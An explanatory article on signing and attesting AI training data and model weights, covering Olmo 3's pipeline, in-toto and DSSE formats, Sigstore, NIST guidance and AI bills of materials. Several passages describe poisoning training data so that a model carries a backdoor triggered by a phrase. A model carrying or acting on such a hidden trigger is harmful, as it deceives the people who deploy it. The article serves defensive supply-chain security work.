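# Provenance and integrity attestations for AI training data and model files

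## What is an attestation, and why ask for one about a model?

An attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement in which a named party says what an identified file or set of files is, where it came from, or how it was made. Software companies publish attestations so that customers, or more often programs acting for them, can check a download before running it. Since about 2023, developers have been extending the practice to the datasets used to train AI models and the weights that result. Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights and some ordinary code can run the model.

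Most people who run a model did not make it. A company may download weights from a public hub for models and datasets, such as Hugging Face, train them further on its own records, and offer the result to customers. It is then relying on files that strangers uploaded. An attestation links a supplier's claim to one exact file and to a name, though the company still has to trust that the claim is true.

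### The making of a language model

Developing a model uses and produces a long series of files, and an attestation can describe any of them. Such a file, or a set of them, is called a build artifact. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a convenient example because Ai2 published the data, code and intermediate results along with the weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of development and gives numbers for each.

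The first stage was collecting the text, most of which came from Common Crawl, an organisation that periodically copies large parts of the web and publishes each copy as a dump. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing training data, describes the three kinds of file in a dump: WARC files keep the raw server responses and page code, WET files hold plain text extracted by Common Crawl, and WAT files hold metadata. The Ai2 team used the WARC files from 104 dumps and extracted the text with a tool of its own choice. Where another project, DCLM, had already run that tool, the team reused DCLM's output, so part of the input was another project's work even at this first stage. The initial web collection came to 252.6 billion documents, and the team added academic PDFs, program code, mathematics and Wikipedia.

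The team filtered those documents by removing pages from blocked addresses, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages that a small classifier did not classify as English. This left 38.8 billion documents. The blocklist and the classifier are files too, and changing either one changes the corpus, the full body of data on which the model trains.

To remove exact copies, the team computed a hash of each document's text, a short value that identical texts share, and kept one document per value. This cut the pool to 12.8 billion documents. Two further passes removed near-copies and repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, leaving 9.7 billion documents and 36.5 trillion bytes of text. The team then sorted the pages by topic and estimated quality, threw out the worst, repeated the best up to seven times, and combined them with the other sources into a training mix of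 about 6 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model works with.

Tokenising uses a tokenizer, a file containing the vocabulary, to turn the text into arrays of token numbers. *Datasets and Data loading*, the guide to Ai2's training software OLMo-core, shows these arrays stored in files with names like data001.npy. Training reads the arrays rather than the web pages. In the simplest loading method the guide describes, the software joins all the documents end to end and cuts the result into equal lengths, so one training example may contain the end of one document and the start of the next.

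Pre-training uses the token files, the training code, a configuration and a software environment to produce checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. For the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, the first phase covered 5.5 trillion tokens. It took about 44 days, including restarts after crashes, and ran on 512 graphics processors at first and 1,024 later. Ettinger and colleagues then did two parallel runs on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering text, merged the results, and finished with a phase on long documents.

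The result, a base model, continues text but does not reliably behave as an assistant. Fine-tuning on much smaller datasets turns it into one. Ai2 did this in three steps, training first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks whose results a program can check. It saved a separate model after each step. The model card, the page describing a release, names datasets for every step. On the *Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct* card, however, the text for the first step names only Dolci-Think-SFT-7B, while the list beneath it also includes Dolci-Instruct-SFT. The card does not make clear how each dataset contributed to this model.

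Finally, the developer releases the weights, a configuration and the tokenizer. Ai2's *Olmo-3-7B-Instruct / tokenizer.json*, for example, is a 7.14-megabyte file. The chain often continues after release. Many people run models on their own computers in a quantized form, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the person who makes the quantized file is usually not the person who released the original.

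### Digest, signature, integrity, provenance, attestation

A digest is the short output of a cryptographic hash function, and its length is the same whatever the size of the input. The function is designed so that changing even one bit of the input gives a different digest, and so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same digest. Hugging Face shows digests beside large files. For example, *olmo-3 / model.safetensors*, a 3.24-megabyte weights file posted by the user yujiepan, has the digest 55dcaa7c53df7d0abe1d51e1729c603a752a767e287be2a355cd5288f25f7dc6 under the common SHA-256 function.

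A digital signature links a digest to the holder of a private key. The signer uses this key to sign the digest, keeps it secret, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the signature but not to produce another. Suppose Ai2 signs the digest of its weights and a user downloads the file from a mirror site. The user recomputes the digest and checks it against the signature with Ai2's public key. If the mirror's operator has substituted another file, the check fails.

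Integrity means that an artifact has not changed since a stated moment. If an archivist records a dataset's digest on 1 March and gets the same value on 1 June, she knows that nobody altered the dataset between those dates, but not whether anyone altered it before 1 March.

Provenance is the record of where an artifact came from, who handled it and what they did to it. The *provenance* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a chronology covering origin, development, ownership, location and changes. A record of how 104 web dumps became a 6-trillion-token mix is one example. Even a record made honestly can differ from what happened. Ettinger and colleagues note that the training mixes they released are reconstructions of the data the runs sampled. These mixes contain every token the model trained on, but they also include the full text of any document that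 contributed even one token.

An attestation joins these pieces. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a specification for describing how software was built, defines it as "an authenticated statement (metadata) about a software artifact or collection of software artifacts", and treats it as a generalisation of ordinary code signing. A bare signature covers a file or its digest and leaves the reader to guess what the signer meant by it. An attestation puts the meaning in writing and signs that. In the format that *Sentry* (2025) adopts for authenticating models and datasets, the innermost part is a statement listing the artifacts concerned and their digests. An invented example: "The weights with digest 55dc… came out of training run 12, which read the dataset with digest 9a41…", signed by the laboratory that did the run. Because the statement names digests and not file names, nobody can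 move it to another file. (Computer-security writers also speak of "remote attestation", in which hardware reports what code it is running. SLSA warns against confusing the two.)

### Unchanged, from a known source, safe

People often confuse three claims about a downloaded model: that the file is unchanged, that it came from a particular source, and that it is safe to use.

An attacker could slip documents into a laboratory's training data so that the finished model gives harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears. If the laboratory doesn't notice, it will compute the digest of the weights, sign it and upload everything. A hospital that downloads the model can correctly conclude from the matching digest that the file is unchanged, and from the signature that it came from the laboratory, but the model is still sabotaged. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) make the general point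 in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a rare trigger switches on.

There are other cases where one of these statements is true and another is false. An honest volunteer who quantizes a model changes every byte of it but may do no harm. Someone who plants a backdoor while quantizing the model can still give the result a valid signature. The signature shows who held the key, as Liu and Tsai observe, but not whether the file is a faithful version of the original weights.

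Descriptions of the available tools do not always distinguish between these statements. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) says of one signing project that a check confirms the model "is exactly what was intended by its creators". This overstates the check, which confirms that the file is what its creators signed. In the hospital's case, they signed something they did not intend. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) is more careful in its account of a trial on Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data. It reports that users know a download has not been "tampered with or misattributed" and need not guess whether a model came from Meta or from an account posing as Meta, which covers only the first two statements.

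A "safe" model file is one that is safe to open and contains a model that behaves well when it runs. Some formats for weights can carry code that runs on loading, but a scanner or a stricter format removes much of that risk. Scanning is less help with the model's behavior, since Tan and colleagues concede that static scanning will not fully detect subtle backdoors. Records of origin help with behavior only indirectly. Users can learn from them whose care and competence to judge. When somebody finds a poisoned dataset or faulty training software, users can also trace which models it went into.

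### Why a model needs records more than a program does

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) bases its account on the difference between symbolic and trained artifacts. Symbolic artifacts include scripts, container images (packaged software environments) and prompt templates, and one can work out their behaviour by inspecting them or regenerating them from source. Trained artifacts are a model's weights, which can be billions of numbers, and everything derived from them. Their behaviour cannot be inferred from inspection alone.

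Hardly anyone reads the source code of the programs they use, and plenty of commercial software comes without it. But for a great deal of software, somebody can read the source and, as a stronger check, compile it again to see whether the same bytes come out. Liu and Tsai cite a figure of more than 96% for the share of packages that continuous tests now reproduce this way in Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Any outsider can therefore catch a tampered package without trusting the people who built it.

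No such test exists for training. Graphics processors add long columns of numbers in whatever order the parts finish, computer arithmetic rounds differently when the order changes, and the small differences compound over millions of steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines give different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus call training "inherently non-reproducible". That may be too strong, since the causes they list lie in parallel hardware and software that engineers could in principle constrain, but it does describe large runs as developers carry them out today. Even if training were reproducible, few customers would pay to repeat it to check a download. Ettinger and colleagues put the training of their 32-billion-weight model at 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at rental prices.

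Quantization falls in between. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, the usual format for running quantized models at home. Of the 198 that held weights, none recorded enough for an outsider to reproduce the published file exactly, partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment. When Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on standard x86 processors. Better records would solve most of the problem for quantization, but outsiders checking the training step have only records to rely on.

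Undisclosed training data makes the problem worse. A program's source code usually explains what it does, but a model's behaviour comes largely from its training data, which developers normally withhold even when they release the weights. Ettinger and colleagues note that the leading open work on reinforcement learning, the last of the three fine-tuning steps, all starts from models whose pre-training data nobody outside the developer has seen. A user of such a model can't search the data for planted documents or look up its sources.

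The record also has to be kept from the start. A build log for ordinary software can in principle be regenerated by building again, but Cesarano and Monperrus argue that training provenance cannot be regenerated, so whatever the developer wrote down at the time is the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was made. Files lost during the process cannot be recovered either. Ai2, which shares more than almost any other developer, released only the last few fine-tuning checkpoints of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct because of what its card calls a checkpointing issue.

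### History: from software to models

Attestations were used for other software before they were applied to models. In December 2020, investigators found that attackers had inserted code into a SolarWinds network-management product while the company was building it, and the altered updates went out under SolarWinds' own valid signature. Signing the finished product was not enough, because customers also needed to know how it was built. A US executive order in May 2021 pushed software suppliers to provide component inventories and evidence about their build processes. The SLSA specification and the signing service Sigstore, which both come up often in this field, date from the same year.

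In October 2023 Google proposed applying both to machine learning. It argued that training is like a software build, because both turn input data into output data, and that a dataset is like a dependency, such as a code library that a program uses. The company also argued that users need to know how a model was created because inspecting the model cannot show whether someone has injected bad behaviour, much as reverse-engineering a compiled program is a poor way to find malware. A later Google paper, *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, argued that the industry could adapt its existing methods.

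The analogy has worked better for the finished model file than for the training that produced it. Weights can be signed like any other file, and that half of the proposal advanced first. Slashdot's *Open Source Coalition Announces 'Model-Signing' with Sigstore* relays Google's April 2025 announcement of the first stable library for signing models, which it developed with NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer. Treating training as a build is harder, because a sceptic cannot repeat a training run as they could a conventional build. In its 2023 post, Google offered its provenance tool only as an experiment for smaller models, and acknowledged that SLSA still needed work on how to describe datasets and pretrained models as dependencies.

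## Which records count as artifacts of secure development for a model?

Engineers usually use "artifact" to mean a file that development produces, such as a compiled program or a set of weights. Guidance on secure development also uses the word for evidence that somebody followed a practice. A folder of checkpoints is an artifact in the first sense, and a log showing that only the training software wrote to that folder is one in the second, because the log supports the claim that nobody tampered with the checkpoints.

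The use of "artifact" to mean evidence comes from NIST's recommended practices for secure development, the *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, February 2022). The framework divides each practice into numbered tasks. Under task PO.3.3, an organisation sets up its development tools to generate artifacts that show the tools' support for its secure practices. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) defines an artifact under this task as "a piece of evidence", and evidence as "grounds for belief or disbelief" or data on which to base proof. The definition of artifact comes from a 2011 NIST specification for a checklist language and is broad enough to cover anything that supports an answer on a checklist.

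Booth, Souppaya and colleagues extended the framework to AI models in a supplement. Their example of an AI-specific artifact is an attestation of a training dataset's integrity and provenance. But two pages after the definition, they recommend hashes or digital signatures for a model "and its components, artifacts, and documentation", where "artifacts" evidently means files. A reader who misses the change in meaning might take a signed checkpoint as proof of secure development. It is safer to call the files build artifacts and the records about them artifacts of secure development.

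Many artifacts of secure development are not attestations. The draft *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) suggests building an audit trail from tools teams already use, such as issue trackers, and making someone responsible for any record the tools can't generate. For a model, the ticket in which a reviewer approved a new dataset would qualify, and so would an access log for the weights. Neither has to include a signature or a digest, but without them an outsider can't easily tell whether the ticket is genuine or which version of the dataset the reviewer saw.

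### NIST's tasks for data, weights and provenance

NIST published the AI supplement, Special Publication 800-218A, in July 2024 because a 2023 executive order required it. The supplement is meant for companies that make models, companies that build products on them, and buyers of those products. It covers sourcing data, training, fine-tuning and evaluating models, and building them into other software, but not running the finished system. Booth and colleagues describe it as a starting point for planning rather than a checklist, and give each task a high, medium or low priority. Within a task, some items are recommendations and others are only "considerations", which an organisation should think about doing.

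Practice PO.3 concerns tools. Booth and colleagues say that automated tools should ideally do the vast majority of the work of securing model development. They also recommend that developers check the security of these tools as often as the risk warrants. These checks also help keep records reliable as evidence, since an attacker who controls the pipeline can make it write false ones.

Practice PS.1 aims to prevent unauthorised access and tampering. The supplement extends it from code to data and weights, with a new high-priority task for each. Booth and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring the integrity of training, testing, fine-tuning and alignment data, and suggest storing the data securely for later reference. They recommend storing weights separately from the data, allowing only indirect access to the weights, and adding protections in proportion to the risk, such as encryption,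 hashes, signatures, approval by several people, or machines with no network connection. They also suggest that developers consider keeping all humans away from the weights. They recommend storing reward models apart from both the AI models and the data. Reward models score a language model's answers during fine-tuning so that training can favour the higher-scoring ones. Evidence of these practices would include access logs, approvals and dated results of repeated digest checks.

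Under PS.2, the developer gives buyers hashes or signatures to verify the model and everything released with it, and signs later changes to the model. PS.3 covers what the developer archives and shares for each release. Booth and colleagues recommend tracking versions of the tools that collected and transformed the data, and documenting the entire training process. They also recommend tracking the provenance of the model, its components and its derivatives, including the libraries and pipelines behind them. They only suggest that developers consider disclosing the provenance of the training data. A developer who does not regard training data as a component of the release could follow all the recommendations without telling customers anything about where the data came from.

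Under practice PW.3, which is new in the supplement, developers check data for signs of poisoning, bias and tampering before using it. They also verify its integrity and, when known, its provenance. They track provenance for all the data they use and document which data have no known provenance. Booth and colleagues concede that verification is impossible in some cases, but argue that tracking the unknowns still helps security. Suppose a laboratory has recorded that one forum archive has no known source. If the model later misbehaves in a way that suggests planted text, investigators can check that archive first. Task PW.4.4 applies the same checks to anything a developer acquires from others, including existing models, datasets and reward models.

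Most of the high priority ratings go to protection and testing. Generating artifacts, publishing hashes and tracking provenance are rated medium, and archiving is rated low. These ratings are only suggestions, but a firm that followed them in order until its budget ran out could have a well-protected model and little evidence to show a buyer.

Booth and colleagues say that ordinary methods for tracking versions and reproducing software suit the code that defines a model's architecture. The final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, where they report "limitations in tracking all aspects of collection, processing, and training". They advise developers to apply secure practices fully where possible, to go as far as they can elsewhere, and to document the parts and artifacts that the practices do not cover. A laboratory that, like Ai2, reuses text extracted by another project could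 record the digest of what it received and state that it kept no record of the extraction. That statement is also an artifact of secure development. Without it, a buyer could not tell whether the laboratory had lost the extraction record, withheld it or never had one.

A later edition of the framework may not include this guidance in its main text. NIST published the version 1.2 draft in December 2025 and closed comments at the end of January 2026. On 30 May 2026, the page for NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* still listed version 1.1 as final. In the draft, Booth and colleagues keep the same definitions of artifact and evidence and add two practices, one on continuous improvement and one on reliable updates. However, the draft's version of PS.1 covers only code, and its change log does not list the supplement's data practice, PW.3, as an addition. If NIST finalises the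 draft in that form, developers will still need the 2024 supplement to version 1.1 for datasets and weights.

Assessors can also use "artifact" in the sense of evidence. In July 2026, the security non-profit CIS and the secure-software industry forum SAFECode announced an updated guide that links SSDF-based practices to the development artifacts that can demonstrate them (CIS and SAFECode, 2026).

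### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a list of the components in a piece of software, in a format that programs can read. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which extends the idea to models and datasets. The cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries wrote it with the European Commission. It contains fifty elements in seven clusters:

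| Cluster | Elements | What they describe |
|---|---:|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The bill of materials itself: author, signature, tool, date, stage at which the author made it |
| System level properties | 9 | The AI system as a whole, its components and the flow of data between them |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, origin, properties and licence |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset's identity, origin, contents and licence |
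| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system, and a link to a hardware list |
| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certifications, security policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics and operating performance |

The document does not require anyone to supply these elements, despite the word "minimum" in its title. The group states that the document creates no requirements, standards or legislation, but notes that laws in some jurisdictions may already cover some elements.

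In the models cluster, the author gives the model's name, identifiers, version, date and producer. The producer can be several companies, such as one that pre-trained the model and another that fine-tuned it. The author also describes the model's capabilities, known limitations and lineage, including any earlier model that the producer fine-tuned or distilled. Other elements cover the architecture and size, inputs and outputs, training techniques, licence, and links to model cards and papers. The author records a hash of the weights or another model file, along with the algorithm used to compute it, or marks the hash as unknown if they don't have access to the file.

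The cluster has no element for the training run. The nearest one, "model training properties", records techniques such as supervised or reinforcement learning, usually by linking to documentation. A bill of materials can therefore list a model and a dataset with correct hashes, but the reader must still trust the author's claim that the dataset was used to train the model.

The datasets cluster records each dataset's name, purpose (pre-training, fine-tuning or evaluation, for example), content and format, identifier (such as a web address), hash and licence. The provenance element covers where the data came from, who created the dataset, and whether they collected it by crawling the web or under a commercial agreement. It can also cover the cleaning, curation and labelling steps and, for synthetic data, the method of generation. In the "sensitivity" element, the author indicates whether the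 dataset includes personal data, copyrighted works, medical or financial records, or material related to national security. The "dependency relationship" element lists the tools that created, labelled or filtered the dataset, and any other dataset from which it largely derives. The remaining element records statistics such as the mean and variance.

Some of the dataset fields suit a table of hospital measurements better than a web corpus. The mean and variance are of little use for describing trillions of words, and the group asks for such figures only "when relevant". Its example of a dataset hash is a single value computed over "the dataset file", but a large corpus fills many files. The dataset cluster also lacks the hash algorithm, version number and date that the models cluster includes. If the list identifies a dataset only by a web address and somebody later updates the files there,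 the address will point to different data from what the model trained on. Authors can add the missing fields, and the group expects its list to grow.

The metadata cluster includes a signature by the SBOM's author, the party that generated the list, which need not be the model's producer. A security firm could examine a public model, then write and sign a bill of materials for it. The firm could compute the model's hash itself, but it would probably have to copy the origin of the training data from the model card. Another metadata element, "generation context", helps by indicating the stage at which the author made the list. Some tools can write the list automatically as the training pipeline reads the data. A list made this way deserves more weight than one that somebody reconstructed from the published files.

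The G7 elements add to the general ones for software, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies revised two months later. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaces a baseline from 2021 and applies to all software, including AI. It has 17 data fields, nine about the SBOM itself and eight about each component. The new fields include component hashes, the author's signature and the generation context. The fields about the SBOM closely match the G7 metadata cluster. CISA and its partners add no elements specific to AI, but they note that the information in model cards and data cards may be useful and refer readers to the G7 document.

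They also allow authors to leave out files that are not code. A company could therefore meet the general baseline for an AI product without mentioning any datasets. It could arguably omit the weights too, since these are numbers rather than code.

CISA and its partners are stricter than the G7 group about missing information. When a field has no value, the author should state whether the value is unknown or withheld, and recipients may treat a list as incomplete if it withholds essential component data. The G7 group tells authors to mark certain values as unknown but does not draw this distinction, which would be valuable for training data. One laboratory may never have recorded where a forum archive came from, while another may know but withhold the source on legal advice. An empty field looks the same in both cases, although a buyer would want to ask the two laboratories different questions.

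CISA also warns that the author's signature assures the recipient only that the list is the one the author created, not that it is accurate and complete. The agencies suggest checking the list with tools that analyse a compiled program for unlisted components. An unlisted dataset is much harder to catch this way, because a model's weights contain no index of the data used to train them.

### Matching records to files

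The table below shows which record a developer should keep for each file, using the example of an invented laboratory that trains a language model on a public web crawl, hires a contractor to label answers, and releases the weights. It draws on NIST's tasks and the G7 elements, but neither NIST nor the G7 group specifies records file by file, so the pairings are an illustration rather than a standard.

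| Build artifact | Record that would serve as evidence | Who can issue it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw crawl | Signed manifest listing each file's digest, source address and download date | The laboratory, or the crawl's publisher for the files it put out | The files have not changed since signing; with the publisher's signature, they are the ones it published |
| Filtered corpus | Attestation naming the digests of the input, filtering code, blocklists, classifiers and output | The laboratory, through its data pipeline | Which inputs and filters the laboratory says it used; a person with all of them could repeat the filtering and compare |
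| Labels and reward models | Signed delivery note for each batch of labels; training record for the reward model naming those batches | The contractor for the labels, the laboratory for the reward model | Which labels the contractor delivered and which ones the laboratory says shaped the reward model |
| Training code and configuration | Signed code changes and a reviewer's approval of the exact version used | The laboratory's engineers and the service that hosts the code | Which accounts wrote and approved the code, and when |
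| Container | Build attestation with the container's digest, plus a bill of materials for its packages | The service that built the container | Which source the container came from and which libraries it holds |
| Checkpoints | Entry made at each save with the digest, step number, configuration and preceding checkpoint's digest | The training software, possibly backed by hardware that reports what code is running | The order of the checkpoints, and any break in the sequence |
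| Final weights | Signed manifest of the release, plus an attestation naming the run that produced it | The laboratory; a model hub can separately record the upload | The user has the files that the laboratory signed, and which run the laboratory says they came from |
| Evaluation results | Signed report naming the digest of the weights, the version of the test and the settings | The laboratory or an outside evaluator | The scores that the issuer reports for this exact model |

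Some of these records are easy to neglect, such as those for the reward model, which usually stays inside the laboratory. The G7 models cluster covers the models that an AI system uses, so a developer might reasonably leave out one used only during training. Yet someone who altered the reward model could steer the finished model towards bad answers. If the laboratory keeps no record, a later investigator may have no way to discover the change.

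Checkpoints need records because long training runs stop and restart from these saved files. Training of the larger Olmo 3 model, for example, restarted after crashes. If somebody replaces a checkpoint in storage before a restart, the run continues from the replacement. A record of the original file's digest would expose the switch, provided the software compares the stored file's digest with it before loading.

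A common weakness in evaluation reports would be giving only the model's name. The laboratory might have tested one checkpoint, fine-tuned it for another week, and released the result under the same name. If the report includes the digest of the tested weights, a buyer can see that the scores belong to different weights. Booth and colleagues recommend fresh vulnerability tests whenever a developer retrains a model or adds data, so each new version should have its own report.

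### Ranking the records by strength

CISA and its partners observe that bills of materials may deserve different levels of trust, but they don't rank them, and neither do NIST or the G7 group. One way to rank them is to ask who would have to lie, make a mistake or be hacked for a record to be false.

The weakest record by that measure is a self-attestation, a producer's own declaration that it follows stated practices. US agencies had to collect such a form from their software suppliers until the government dropped the requirement. A single dishonest or badly informed official can make the declaration false. It also usually names no particular file, so nobody can compare it with the model they have. It does give customers a basis for holding the producer accountable if they learn the declaration was false.

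A signed statement is stronger if it includes the files' digests, even if an employee writes it after the work is over. The employee could still lie or misremember, but the claim concerns specific files, so other evidence could contradict it. For example, if the laboratory states that it trained on the corpus with digest 9a41… and a leaked configuration lists a different digest, the laboratory has to explain the difference.

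The next kind of record is one that the laboratory's tools generate during the work, which is what NIST has in mind in PO.3.3. It doesn't rely on anyone's memory, and falsifying it requires interfering with the pipeline. That may be easy for an administrator or an intruder with an administrator's password. A company can make it harder by keeping the signing key out of reach of the people who run the training jobs. It can also send each record straight to a log that an outside body keeps, so that nobody at the company can alter the record unnoticed. An insider could still make the pipeline record something false in the first place.

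The strongest records come from systems the developer does not control. An outside evaluator might compute the digest of the weights itself before testing them, or a cloud company might run the build and sign the result. Special hardware can also report which code it is running. To falsify such a record, someone must corrupt the outside party, break its system, or feed it false inputs, which is often the easiest. For example, an evaluator can report accurate scores for weights the developer does not intend to release, and only a buyer who compares digests would notice. Outside parties may also have their own interests. A labelling contractor is independent of the developer but has a reason to make its own work look careful.

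The ranking measures how hard a record is to falsify, not how much a buyer learns from it. A model hub's upload record may be difficult to dispute, but it shows little beyond who uploaded which file and when. The laboratory's own account of how it filtered its corpus is much easier to fake, but it is much more useful to a buyer worried about poisoned data.

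## How is an attestation made, signed and checked?

Suppose a university group publishes a dataset of medical questions in three files: questions.jsonl, answers.jsonl and README.md. The group wants people who download the dataset to be able to confirm that they have the complete, unaltered second release. Developers use the formats and checks in this example for real software and models.

### From files to a signed statement

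The group's software computes the SHA-256 digest of each file and writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file name with its digest. A real SHA-256 digest has 64 characters, but four are enough here:

```
questions.jsonl   4be1…
answers.jsonl     90c7…
README.md         d35a…
```

The manifest gives no hint of what the files are or what the group is claiming about them. The group therefore puts the list into an in-toto statement. In-toto is an open framework for recording how software is made, and SLSA recommends its format for attestations. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines four fields. Simplified, the group's statement looks like this:

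```
_type           in-toto statement, version 1
subject         questions.jsonl   sha256: 4be1…
                answers.jsonl     sha256: 90c7…
                README.md         sha256: d35a…
predicateType   dataset release, version 1
predicate       release: 2
                date: 5 March 2026
                licence: CC BY 4.0
```

The subject lists the files, the predicate contains the claim about them, and the predicate type identifies the kind of claim. A real statement is written in JSON, a text format for structured data, and uses web addresses to identify the types. The type matters because in-toto attestations are meant mainly for automated policy engines, programs that accept or reject files by fixed rules. A program that recognises the "dataset release" type can locate the release number.

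In-toto matches files to the subject list only by digest, and file names are optional. If somebody swapped the names of the questions and answers files, both digests would still be in the list, so a program that checked only digests would accept the swap. Somebody could swap a training set and an evaluation set the same way, so a careful checker also compares names.

Next, the group signs the statement. A signature over the bytes alone would leave open how to interpret them, and an attacker might pass a signed message of one kind to a program that expects another. The Dead Simple Signing Envelope, or DSSE, prevents this by signing the type of the content together with the content. Sigstore's *package dsse* gives the formula for the string that the software signs:

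```
"DSSEv1" + space + length of type + space + type
         + space + length of content + space + content
```

If the group's statement is 612 bytes long, the string that the group signs begins `DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 612 {`, where 28 is the length of the type's name. Because the string includes both lengths, nobody can move characters from the type into the content without changing the string. The envelope contains the statement, its type and one or more signatures. It keeps the exact bytes that the group signed, so the recipient's software can check the signature without first rearranging the JSON into a standard order.

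The recipient's software then rebuilds the string and tests the signature with the public key of a signer it recognises. It decodes the statement, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the subject list. Finally, it applies the recipient's own rules to the predicate. An envelope may include a hint about which key to try, but the software can't rely on it for security because an attacker could have written it.

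The statement may give several digests for one file, each from a different hash function. In-toto requires only one of them to match, provided the producer and recipient have agreed to accept that function. A recipient who accepts an outdated function alongside SHA-256 therefore gets only the protection that the outdated function provides.

### A changed byte, the wrong signer, an old release

Each of these failures gets past most of the checks:

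| Check | One byte of answers.jsonl changed | An impostor signs an altered copy | A mirror serves release 1 as current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature fits the statement | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Signer is the expected one | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| File digests match | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| Release meets the recipient's rule | Pass | Pass | **Fail**, if there is such a rule |

When one byte of a file changes, the signature is still valid because it covers the statement, which has not changed. Only the digest comparison fails. In March 2026, a flaw in the handling of this comparison came to light in sigstore-ruby, a library that checks signatures for Ruby programs. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-31830 Detail*, versions before 0.2.3 did not pass on the failure when a file's digest differed from the one in the statement. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-mhg6-2q2v-9h2c*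 (2026) explains that all the other checks pass for a substituted file because none depends on the file's contents. Any program relying on the library for this kind of attestation would have accepted the wrong file if it came with a genuine signature.

In-toto's general procedure accepts a file if it matches any entry in the subject list, so a program that checked the group's files one at a time would not detect that answers.jsonl was missing. OpenSSF's tool for models compares the whole manifest. In a demonstration, Red Hat signed a model, deleted its configuration file and ran the check again, which failed with the message "Signature mismatch". The message is a little misleading, because the signature was valid and the mismatch was in the list of files.

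An impostor who alters a file can also recompute the digests, write a new statement and sign it with their own key. The result is internally consistent, so the recipient can detect the forgery only by knowing in advance who should have signed. For its signed Granite models, IBM gives users a command that includes the expected identity, Granite.Preview@ibm.com, and the service that vouches for it. If a user instead copied the identity from the downloaded signature file, an impostor's signature would pass the check, because it would be compared with the impostor's own identity.

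Old releases are harder to catch. Suppose the group withdrew release 1 after finding planted wrong answers in it. A mirror could keep serving release 1 with its original attestation, and every cryptographic check would pass because the group signed those files. To catch this, the recipient needs a rule about the predicate, such as "release 2 or later". Sigstore's *In-Toto Attestations* includes a sample policy that compares a timestamp in the predicate with a date the user has set. Somebody has to update such a rule for each new release, and a user who doesn't know about release 2 can't write it. The group could help by publishing a signed list of its current releases for users' software to fetch separately.

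### Linking a key to a name

A signature proves that somebody used a particular private key. To conclude that the university group signed the dataset, a recipient must also know that the key belongs to the group. Sigstore, a free signing service, makes this link through an ordinary login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the procedure for models, and it would work in the same way for the group's dataset:

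1. The signing software creates a new key pair and asks the signer to log in with an account at Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The login service returns a token confirming the account's identity.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links the new public key to that identity. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model.
3. The software signs the envelope. It no longer needs the private key and can delete it.
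4. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a public record to which Sigstore can add entries but from which nobody can quietly remove them. The log returns a proof that it includes the entry.
5. The software packs the envelope, the certificate and the proof into one file, called a bundle, which the group publishes beside the dataset.

Recipients can check the bundle years after the certificate expires because the log entry shows that the group signed while the certificate was valid. They still have to supply the identity they expect and the login service that verifies it.

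The signer can also be an automated job. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) lists support for jobs on GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud and Buildkite. For a GitHub job, the signing identity includes the names of the repository and the file that defines the job. A recipient can then require that a model came from one particular pipeline, rather than trusting everyone who can log in to a company account.

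Sigstore does not stop someone who steals the group's login from signing as the group. The thief would get a real certificate, and recipients would see the expected name. The group can find such a signature in the log, but only if it looks for entries under its own name. The Sigstore project tells signers to do this and is developing a tool to automate it. A small group that never looks would probably learn of the theft from its users.

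The traditional alternative is a long-lived key, which the group would create once and guard for years. Anyone who copied the key could sign in the group's name until recipients learned not to trust it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns of such leaks and calls short-lived certificates an emerging standard, although the signature format it recommends also works with long-lived keys. The guide uses the SolarWinds attack as its example of a leaked key, but the example fits poorly because SolarWinds signed the altered product itself and would have done the same with a short-lived certificate.

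Long-lived keys have advantages. They work on machines with no internet connection, don't depend on a login at Google or GitHub, and leave no public record of what a laboratory signed and when. A signer can also keep the key in a hardware device that makes it difficult to copy. However, recipients have to get the public key from a source they already trust. They can't rely on the copy in the bundle, because an impostor's bundle would include the impostor's key.

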